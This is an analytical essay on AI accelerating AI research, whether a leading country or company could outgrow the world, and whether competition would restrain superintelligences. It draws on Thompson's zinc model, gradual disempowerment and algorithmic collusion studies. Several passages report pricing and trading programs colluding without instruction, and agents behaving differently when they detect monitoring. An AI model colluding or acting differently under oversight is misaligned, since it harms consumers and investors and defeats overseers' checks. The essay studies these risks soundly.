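If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply labour by between four and nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the increase must be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

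The argument is weakest at its first step. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the one OpenAI had in 2024, a year late. Each company sped up about twofold, once, and nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not yet good enough. On this reading, most of the change came from training models to reason. Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure used coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for as heavily. The objection is a good one, and the public evidence can't rule it out. METR's staff saw more evidence than the public did, but outsiders can't weigh what Anthropic removed.

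Google DeepMind, another leading developer, had measured no significant speed-up by October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

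In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both this and the October account could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and the index could stay steady even if AI was helping a great deal. But the October account is stronger evidence because it is based on measurements, not a remark in an interview. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and Google hasn't, the gap between them should be growing by about a month every month, which would soon be obvious.

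### The sevenfold fall in loss

The most dramatic recent figure is for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's published results for 13 of its models, tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's unreleased model from the calculation.

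Dividing the doubling time of three and a half months by seven would give half a month, making a three-month lead worth a factor of 64. But loss is a poor measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. METR has noticed the mismatch too, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two indices of capability did not.

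The faster fall may also be temporary. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a stock of spare computing power within a few months. GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on the loss of GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, which fits this explanation. A company can clear such a backlog only once. Don't Worry About the Vase also notes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

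### Outgrowing the world without force

Under steady exponential growth, a leader that stays a fixed time ahead is always larger by the same factor. If the growth rate keeps rising, that factor rises too, as in Bostrom's equation. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether a leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, without attacking anyone. It starts from the same feedback as Erdil and Besiroglu, in which a country spends its output on AI and robot workers, which produce more output.

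In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*~0~/(1 − *kY*~0~*t*),

where *Y*~0~ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. Take a leader with 60 per cent of world output and a follower with 40, and let the leader start by growing at 10 per cent a year. The follower then starts at 6.7 per cent. After five years the leader has 67 per cent of the total, after nine years 86 per cent, and shortly before the end of the tenth year 98 per cent. The follower has lost nothing and has almost tripled its output. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year ten, so it must fail before then, but the leader could be far ahead by that point.

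A leader needs more than half of world output for this to work. The United States has about a quarter, and if it stopped trading, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share enough, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's could grow eightfold, though a share of a quarter could not. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give the United States about 73 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

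No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that cut off trade would suffer large economic losses at first. Making advanced chips, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought answers that the leader could reduce trade gradually, or threaten to leave and negotiate better terms. If its output doubled at least once a year, the leader would soon recover from even a large loss.

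Forethought is most convinced by the objection that others could copy the leader. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model made similar models much easier for others to build. Companies that buy a robot can take it apart to see how it works. To prevent copying, a leader would have to forbid many profitable sales against the wishes of its own companies, and keep out spies and hackers.

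Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country. An American AI company might earn a lot by telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots, but the robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance that extended today's controls on chip exports.

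Even so, followers would have to copy the leader quickly to keep the shares level. In the 60 and 40 per cent example, the leader gains nearly a third of its advantage in share in the last year, when followers have the least time to react.

A country might also claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would dwarf every economy on Earth. If each country took space resources in proportion to its output, no country's share would rise. But a country that temporarily produced 90 per cent of the world's output could make its position permanent, because countries that later caught up in technology would find the resources already taken.

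Forethought thinks a single company could conceivably do the same, though it calls this unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then need to own more productive equipment than everyone else, and the world has about $400 trillion of it. If the company acquired $1 trillion of self-replicating machines and their number doubled every month, it would own $512 trillion of them nine months later. Monthly doubling would be the hard part, because Forethought itself estimated that doubling would take about a year in the period just after AI can do all human work. At that rate the company would need more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might already have improved itself greatly by the time the company started building.

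### Measurements that would settle the matter

Dated test results for unreleased models would be the most useful evidence. If an outside body tested each leading company's best internal model every month, anyone could see how long the second company took to reach the first one's level, and whether that time was growing. The tests would have to be hard enough to tell the best models apart, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Pretraining loss could be a second check, but companies divide text into different units and test on different material. Measuring loss per character on a shared, secret text would make the comparison much fairer.

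Another experiment could measure how much the leading company gains from models its rivals can't use. The company could limit half of its research teams to publicly available models for three months and let the other half use its best internal ones. If both halves made similar progress, rivals would be getting almost the same help, and the lead should stay short. If the teams with internal models made much more progress, that would mean having the best models helps a company extend its lead.

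The company should judge those teams by the improvements they find, because the amount of code they write can be very misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make a researcher a little more than twice as productive. Cotra's tenfold figure is much higher, but it includes every kind of help from AI.

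The outgrowing argument depends on how quickly automated factories can reproduce themselves and how quickly other countries can copy them. Nobody has built a fully self-reproducing factory, so the speed of reproduction is a guess. Researchers could start measuring the speed of copying now by recording, for each major new robot or chip, how many months pass before a factory in another country makes one as good at a similar cost.

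## Would competition still restrain systems that outthink people?

Hanson expects that followers will keep copying the leader and that no single superintelligence will dominate. If so, competition would limit what each system controls, but people could still end up with very little. If ten superintelligences each held a tenth of the world's resources, nothing would be left for anyone else.

### Why a stronger party might leave people something

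*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) makes the most direct argument that people would fare better than that. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines a superintelligence that needs zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. People own the zinc, which the superintelligence can buy or steal. It buys the zinc if governments can punish theft and punishing costs them less than the theft does. Thompson then supposes that the superintelligence is too strong for anyone to punish, and looks at three situations.

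If several equally strong superintelligences each control a territory, people can move between them. Suppose that one of them takes everything its people have in the first year and gains *G*. They move part of their mining to a rival's territory, so it gets only *L* in each later year. If it takes a moderate amount instead, they stay and it gets *M* every year. Let *δ* be the value it puts today on a unit of zinc a year from now. Moderation pays if

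*M*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *G* + *δL*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (*G* − *M*)/(*G* − *L*). With invented values of 100 for *G*, 40 for *M* and 20 for *L*, *δ* must be at least 0.75.

If there is only one superintelligence, people can't turn to a competitor. But if it takes all the zinc they mine this year, they won't mine much next year. The same formula therefore applies, and a patient monopolist taxes people instead of robbing them. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down to rule a territory gains from its prosperity.

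In the situation Thompson considers bleakest, the superintelligence has only one chance to steal and no stake in later years. People can then produce just enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal, and ask for payment before they produce more. Let *E* be the value to the superintelligence of the zinc it buys, measured on delivery, *I* the value of ignoring people and doing something else, and *β* the factor by which it discounts the zinc's value for the wait. The superintelligence pays if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

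| People's position | When the superintelligence holds back | What people get if it does | What they get if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can move to a rival | *δ* ≥ (*G* − *M*)/(*G* − *L*) | They lose a moderate amount every year | They lose everything once, then a smaller amount each year to the rival |
| One monopolist rules them | The same | They lose a moderate amount every year | They lose everything, every year |
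| They can withhold output from a one-time thief | *β* ≥ *I*/*E* | They sell zinc at the market price, paid in advance | They live at subsistence, undisturbed |

Thompson's payoffs support only part of his claim that people's welfare gets steadily worse from one situation to the next. Welfare does fall when governments lose the power to punish theft, and again when people with an impatient ruler lose the chance to leave. But the last step doesn't follow, because he ranks both selling zinc in advance and living undisturbed at subsistence above losing a moderate amount, so people appear to do best in the bleakest situation. Thompson presumably has in mind that a productive population paying heavy taxes could well be richer than one at subsistence, but his model doesn't include this.

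Rivalry also matters less in the model than its name suggests. A patient superintelligence follows the same rule with or without rivals, and the formula doesn't determine how large the moderate amount is. Competition matters only to people whose ruler is impatient. Even then, Thompson has to assume that the rival takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or happens to be more benevolent.

He expects a superintelligence to be patient because a program with backups has no natural lifespan, but its patience also depends on how fast it can grow what it steals. If it can invest what it takes and own a third more a year later, its *δ* is 0.75, because a unit today is worth 1.33 next year. If its resources double every year, *δ* is 0.5, and in the example it takes everything. Human output would have to grow at a similar pace to make restraint worthwhile again. Explosive growth would therefore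 weaken the main reason for restraint when the total effect was largest.

Even a restrained superintelligence could treat people harshly. Thompson acknowledges that his logic covers slavery, in which a patient owner would give people food, medical care and education for as long as this raised their output. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and it cares only about the short term. Some researchers want to build AIs with short-term goals, hoping they will seek less power, but he warns that this could make a powerful AI more predatory.

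### When land is worth more than labour

This depends on *M* being larger than *L*, meaning that people left in place must produce more for the superintelligence than it could get after taking everything they have. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might mine zinc faster than any person, but an hour of its computing could be worth far more if spent designing machines, so it would do better to leave the mining to people.

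In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replied that comparative advantage shows only that trade beats leaving each other alone, not that it beats taking the other side's property. Suppose a farmer grows 10 tonnes of food a year on a plot, and a superintelligence can tax away 4 without discouraging her. If its own machines could get the equivalent of 50 tonnes a year from the same plot, *M* is 4 and *L* is 50. Thompson's condition then fails for every *δ* below one. A more patient superintelligence has even more reason to take the plot, because it puts more value on the later years in which it would have the land.

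Withholding output doesn't help the farmer either. Thompson assumes that people who live at subsistence have too little zinc to be worth robbing. But they still occupy land and use water and energy, which the superintelligence could want.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people could find work at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A farmer would have employed any of them at a low enough price, but tractors had pushed that price below the cost of feed.

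Human labour would probably keep its value as long as an important task still needed people, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model. Thompson's premise is therefore strongest while automation is incomplete. Once machines can do everything, nobody has to pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. Some people would still prefer a human nurse or priest, but they would need incomes to pay for one, and a superintelligence would have no reason to share their preference.

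Thompson considers a case where the superintelligence wants nothing that people have but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting the air. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer if they have nothing it wants.

People might instead live on what they own. They hold nearly all the world's land and companies today, and owners can collect rent even if they can't work as well as a machine. Hanson has argued that AIs would have reason to respect property law because they would need it to deal with one another, and robbing people would put it at risk. Barnett's AIs, which seek legal rights and trade their labour, would also live under such a law. But a group can enforce strict property law among its own members and exclude everyone else from its protection. European settlers in North America sued each other in court over land boundaries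 while their governments were taking land from the people already living there.

### How competition could push people out

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy and the state even if no AI ever steals anything. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill most of these roles, organisations would lose little by ignoring people's wishes.

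Competition speeds this up because human involvement is slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the economy belongs to companies that let AI make their decisions and grow by 10 per cent a year, and the other half to companies that wait for human approval and grow by 5 per cent. After 30 years, the companies with human approval have more than quadrupled, but their share of the economy has fallen from a half to a fifth. After 60 years it is about 6 per cent. A manager who understood this could still decide to remove the approval step, because keeping it would only make her own company fall behind.

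Kulveit and his co-authors expect the same pressure on governments, with each change making the next one easier. As wages shrink, more of a government's revenue comes from companies that run on AI, and those companies gain influence over the law. Voters can object, but a government that no longer needs their taxes or military service has less to fear from them.

Oil-rich countries give some idea of how this might go. Many governments that live on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, but it already had strong courts, parties and unions. This suggests that the institutions people build before they lose their bargaining power matter a great deal.

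An obvious objection is that people can give up decisions without giving up ownership. Shareholders in a company run by AI would still collect dividends, much as most shareholders today leave decisions to managers they have never met. That is a good answer as long as courts uphold their ownership, but Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that political institutions would keep doing so for people who contributed nothing. They don't estimate how fast this would happen, and slow change would give voters decades to pass laws against it. But their argument doesn't depend on a superintelligence that wants zinc, and it gets stronger as competition increases, so Hanson's case against domination by a single system doesn't answer it.

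### Learning programs that keep prices high

Thompson's superintelligences compete for people, but he notes that if they colluded, people would be in the same position as under a monopolist. Economists have good evidence from simulations that even very simple learning programs can collude without anyone telling them to.

The standard experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two programs sell similar products and repeatedly set their prices. Using Q-learning, each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from charging each possible price, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. After each round, it updates one estimate based on the profit it earned. At first it often tries prices at random, but over time it increasingly chooses the price with the highest estimated profit.

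Neither program is told that it has a rival, and the two cannot send each other messages. When one undercuts the other, it wins extra customers for a round, but the other program's table then changes and its prices fall too. The first program's entries for undercutting drop until keeping the price high has the higher value. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the two programs settled on prices that earned them about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. With three programs the share was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent.

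High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and over the following rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar test on a neural-network program, which lowered its price after a rival's cut and generally raised it after a rival's increase. Newer learning methods can also reach high prices with much less training than Q-learning needs.

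*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of such experiments, reports that programs learn to compete rather than collude if they can't observe each other's prices or give too little weight to later rounds. They also earn less when the prices they can choose from are more finely spaced. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence of collusion is still the rise in margins at neighbouring German petrol stations that both used pricing software.

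Patience has an awkward role here. In the simplest textbook case, *n* sellers split a monopoly's profit equally. One that undercuts the others takes all of it for one round and gets nothing afterwards. Collusion can then last if

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*,

where *δ* is now the value of profit one round later. Two sellers need a *δ* of 0.5, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. With the numbers used earlier for Thompson's model, and one round a year, any superintelligence patient enough not to rob people would also be patient enough to collude with up to three others.

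Fast reactions make collusion easier still. A superintelligence that valued next year's profit at half of this year's would value tomorrow's at 99.8 per cent of today's. If such systems noticed and punished undercutting within a day, more than 500 of them could in theory keep prices up. The calculation shows only that collusion is possible, and in practice a group that large would struggle to find out who had undercut whom. But it is a reason to doubt that a few very capable systems would compete as hard as a few supermarkets do.

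### Traders that collude, and traders that plan

Collusion is harder in financial markets than among shops because traders don't post a price that rivals can watch. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes how Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji tested whether learning programs would collude there anyway. In their simulated market, several Q-learning programs receive private information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on it, the price moves at once and each earns little, but if they all hold back, they can profit from it for longer.

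The programs learned to hold back from heavy trading when prices contained very little random noise or a lot of it, but not in between. With little noise, the price shows whether somebody has traded too heavily. The programs learned that if the price passed a certain threshold, the others would start to trade aggressively, and that this cost more than the extra trading had earned.

When there is a lot of noise, nobody can detect heavy trading, and the programs avoid it because of what the three economists call "artificial stupidity". A program tries a large trade, loses money through bad luck and lowers its estimate of that trade's value so far that it never tries it again, so it never learns that large trades are profitable on average. Every program makes the same mistake, and they all profit from it. Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that in both cases the programs end up not acting aggressively,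 "and in the long run, it's good for them". Other investors lose out because the market becomes less liquid and its prices contain less information.

A superintelligence would be unlikely to make the mistake behind artificial stupidity, so greater intelligence would remove that kind of collusion and might make noisy markets more competitive. Collusion through punishment should survive, since it depends on noticing what rivals do and looking ahead. Superintelligences could also collude by talking to each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites simulated auctions in which sellers' AI agents were more inclined to collude when they could communicate. The inclination varied between models, and the agents behaved differently when told that someone was overseeing them.

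The same economists then gave their programs the ability to plan. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) adds investors who follow trends, buying when a price has risen and selling when it has fallen. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. The planning programs buy together and push the price to, say, $106. The trend followers see the rise and buy too, and the programs sell to them before the price falls back to $102.

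Coordinating on a bubble is harder than keeping a price high. Once the bubble is large, each program would gain by selling before the others, and if no bubble forms, the programs have little to punish one another with. They still found strategies that overcame both problems without communicating, by combining several price thresholds. These strategies did the most damage when trend following was strong. Prices swung more widely and went through what Goldstein describes as crash-like reversals.

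Nobody has shown that trading algorithms in real markets collude without an agreement, because the available data don't record which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein argues that the simulations are still credible because a program, unlike a human volunteer, has no awareness of being in an experiment. That is true of a Q-learning table but not of the general models that trading firms are now trying out, some of which have behaved differently in tests when they detected signs of monitoring. The simulated programs also learn alongside the same few rivals for a very long time, whereas real firms keep replacing their software. The experiments are good evidence that rivals can collude in this way, but much weaker evidence of how often they would.

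### Traders that people cannot read

Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier thinks AI agents differ in kind from existing trading programs. The program that set off the flash crash followed a rule that regulators could later state in one sentence. An AI agent's rule is spread across a very large number of trained parameters, and Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that people may be unable to translate it into any concepts they have.

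Economists usually study asymmetric information, where one person knows a fact that another doesn't. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will rise, but each knows what the other means by a rise. Brunnermeier describes a deeper problem he calls asymmetric understanding, where one side can reliably predict how the other will respond to events, but the other's best picture of it is systematically wrong. AI agents have learned from much of what people have written about themselves, so they may understand people well without people being able to understand them.

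His main example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. He adds that mystery alone is not enough. Doctors used aspirin for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked, and their ignorance did no harm because aspirin always has the same effects and doesn't change its behaviour to outwit a doctor.

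In a market full of such agents, Brunnermeier expects people to stop steadying prices. An investor who sees a share fall sharply will buy it if she thinks others are overreacting. But if she has no idea why the AI agents are selling, she stays out, and the price falls further. He also fears that agents could manoeuvre a central bank into having to rescue them, and that the bank would realise this only afterwards.

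He calls circuit breakers, the automatic trading halts that helped end the flash crash, partly an illusion. He accepts that they have worked, because a halt gives people time to find out what is going on. But if people can't understand the agents, extra minutes don't help much, and the agents can exploit the halt as they would any other rule. They could trigger one deliberately to shut out rivals, or take positions in advance for when trading resumes.

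A kill switch that turned off all AI trading might be worse. Programs supply most of the buying and selling that other traders rely on, so a sudden stop would leave firms with half-finished trades and nobody to trade with. The Bank of England is less pessimistic. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden has warned that AI agents could amplify price swings if they all react in the same way (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is nevertheless looking into kill switches (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*).

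Brunnermeier would rather change how markets work in advance. The table lists his main proposals. He acknowledges that separate markets and human approval have drawbacks.

| Proposal | Purpose | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate markets for slow, simple orders and for fast AI trading | People can still trade if the AI market fails, which also makes a kill switch more practical | Each market has fewer buyers and sellers in normal times |
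| Auctions at intervals, some at random times, with less detailed public data | Colluding agents can't easily see who broke ranks or punish them quickly | Everyone waits longer to trade |
| Liability for the result, with the burden of proof on the trader | Regulators need no evidence of messages or intent | Innocent firms whose programs react alike could look guilty |
| A required mix of AI designs | Agents with different designs find it harder to coordinate | Some firms would have to use a design they consider worse |
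| Human approval for large trades | A person is answerable | People may approve trades they don't understand |
| A better model for the regulator than any on the market | Regulators can test what firms want to release | The state would need access to the most capable AI before anyone else |

He wants central banks to follow blunt, simple rules too, because complicated rules give a clever opponent more to exploit. If a bank wants to be unpredictable, he thinks it should use genuine randomness within announced limits, since agents would work out any hidden pattern.

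Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and he thinks the advantages of AI in finance "likely outweigh the downside risks". He expects cheaper financial advice, better fraud detection and faster supervision. His argument is also informal, with almost none of the equations usual at Jackson Hole, as the reporter Ann Saphir noted.

Brunnermeier's AlphaGo example partly undermines the claim that AI agents differ in kind. Commentators did work out the point of move 37, and he accepts that the asymmetry disappeared once they had. This suggests that understanding is delayed rather than permanently blocked, though a delay could be very costly in a market. Opaque trading rules are not new. By Zuckerman's account, more than half of the patterns Renaissance was finding by 1997 were ones its own researchers couldn't fully explain. But a trader that people can't understand and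 that also deliberately adapts to them would be new.

Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago, who responded to the paper at the meeting, doubts that people would face AI agents alone. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, he asks whether the contest is really between people with AI on both sides. He adds that people are hard to read too, and that finance already has ways to deal with this. A lender who can't tell what a borrower will do asks for collateral, and regulators limit how much any one firm can borrow. This is his best reply, because collateral protects a lender whether or not anyone can explain the borrower's decisions.

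Rajan is also less worried about AI agents acting in unison. He asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three different verses. This is weak evidence, because all three kept the white fleece and the faithful lamb. Three trading agents could likewise explain themselves in different words and all sell the same share. Better evidence comes from a study that Brunnermeier also cites, in which agents built on language models coordinated less than Q-learning programs did, though they also behaved less predictably. If the lower coordination holds for more capable models, collusion will be rarer than the simulations suggest.

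### Markets and companies as superintelligences

Some people think markets and companies are superintelligences that the world has lived with for centuries. The price of wheat reflects what millions of farmers, bakers and shippers know, and no person could calculate it from scratch. An aircraft maker designs machines that no single engineer fully understands. Yet laws and rivals keep markets and companies under control, so perhaps they could do the same with AI.

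Yudkowsky's usual answer is that a crowd knows more than one person but doesn't necessarily think better. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move online and voted on it. A company can do far more than any employee if it can divide the work into pieces, but each piece still has to be simple enough for one person to understand. Bostrom accepts that a large enough group of smaller minds could count as a superintelligence, but he sets the standard well above any existing organisation.

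Companies have not always stayed under control, either. The English East India Company gained the right to tax Bengal in 1765, and by the early 1800s it had an army of nearly 200,000 men. Like Thompson's monopolist, it had a long-term interest in the province's prosperity, yet even after a famine killed more than a million people there in 1770, it collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. Many of its officials wanted to get rich quickly and go home, so they were much less patient than the Company's own interest required. A superintelligence might not have that problem, but rival superintelligences could if the people running them were in a hurry.

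The strongest rebuttal is that control of a company, when it works, depends on the people inside it and on officials who can understand what they do. Employees can resign, refuse an order, talk to a journalist or join a rival. The officials who investigate a company are about as clever as its managers, think at the same speed and can understand its letters. Even the East India Company depended on such people, and in 1772 a parliamentary committee could summon Robert Clive, who had conquered Bengal for the company, and make him explain where his fortune came from. If AI agents did all of a company's work, no employee could refuse an order or give evidence, and a committee might not understand the answers it got.
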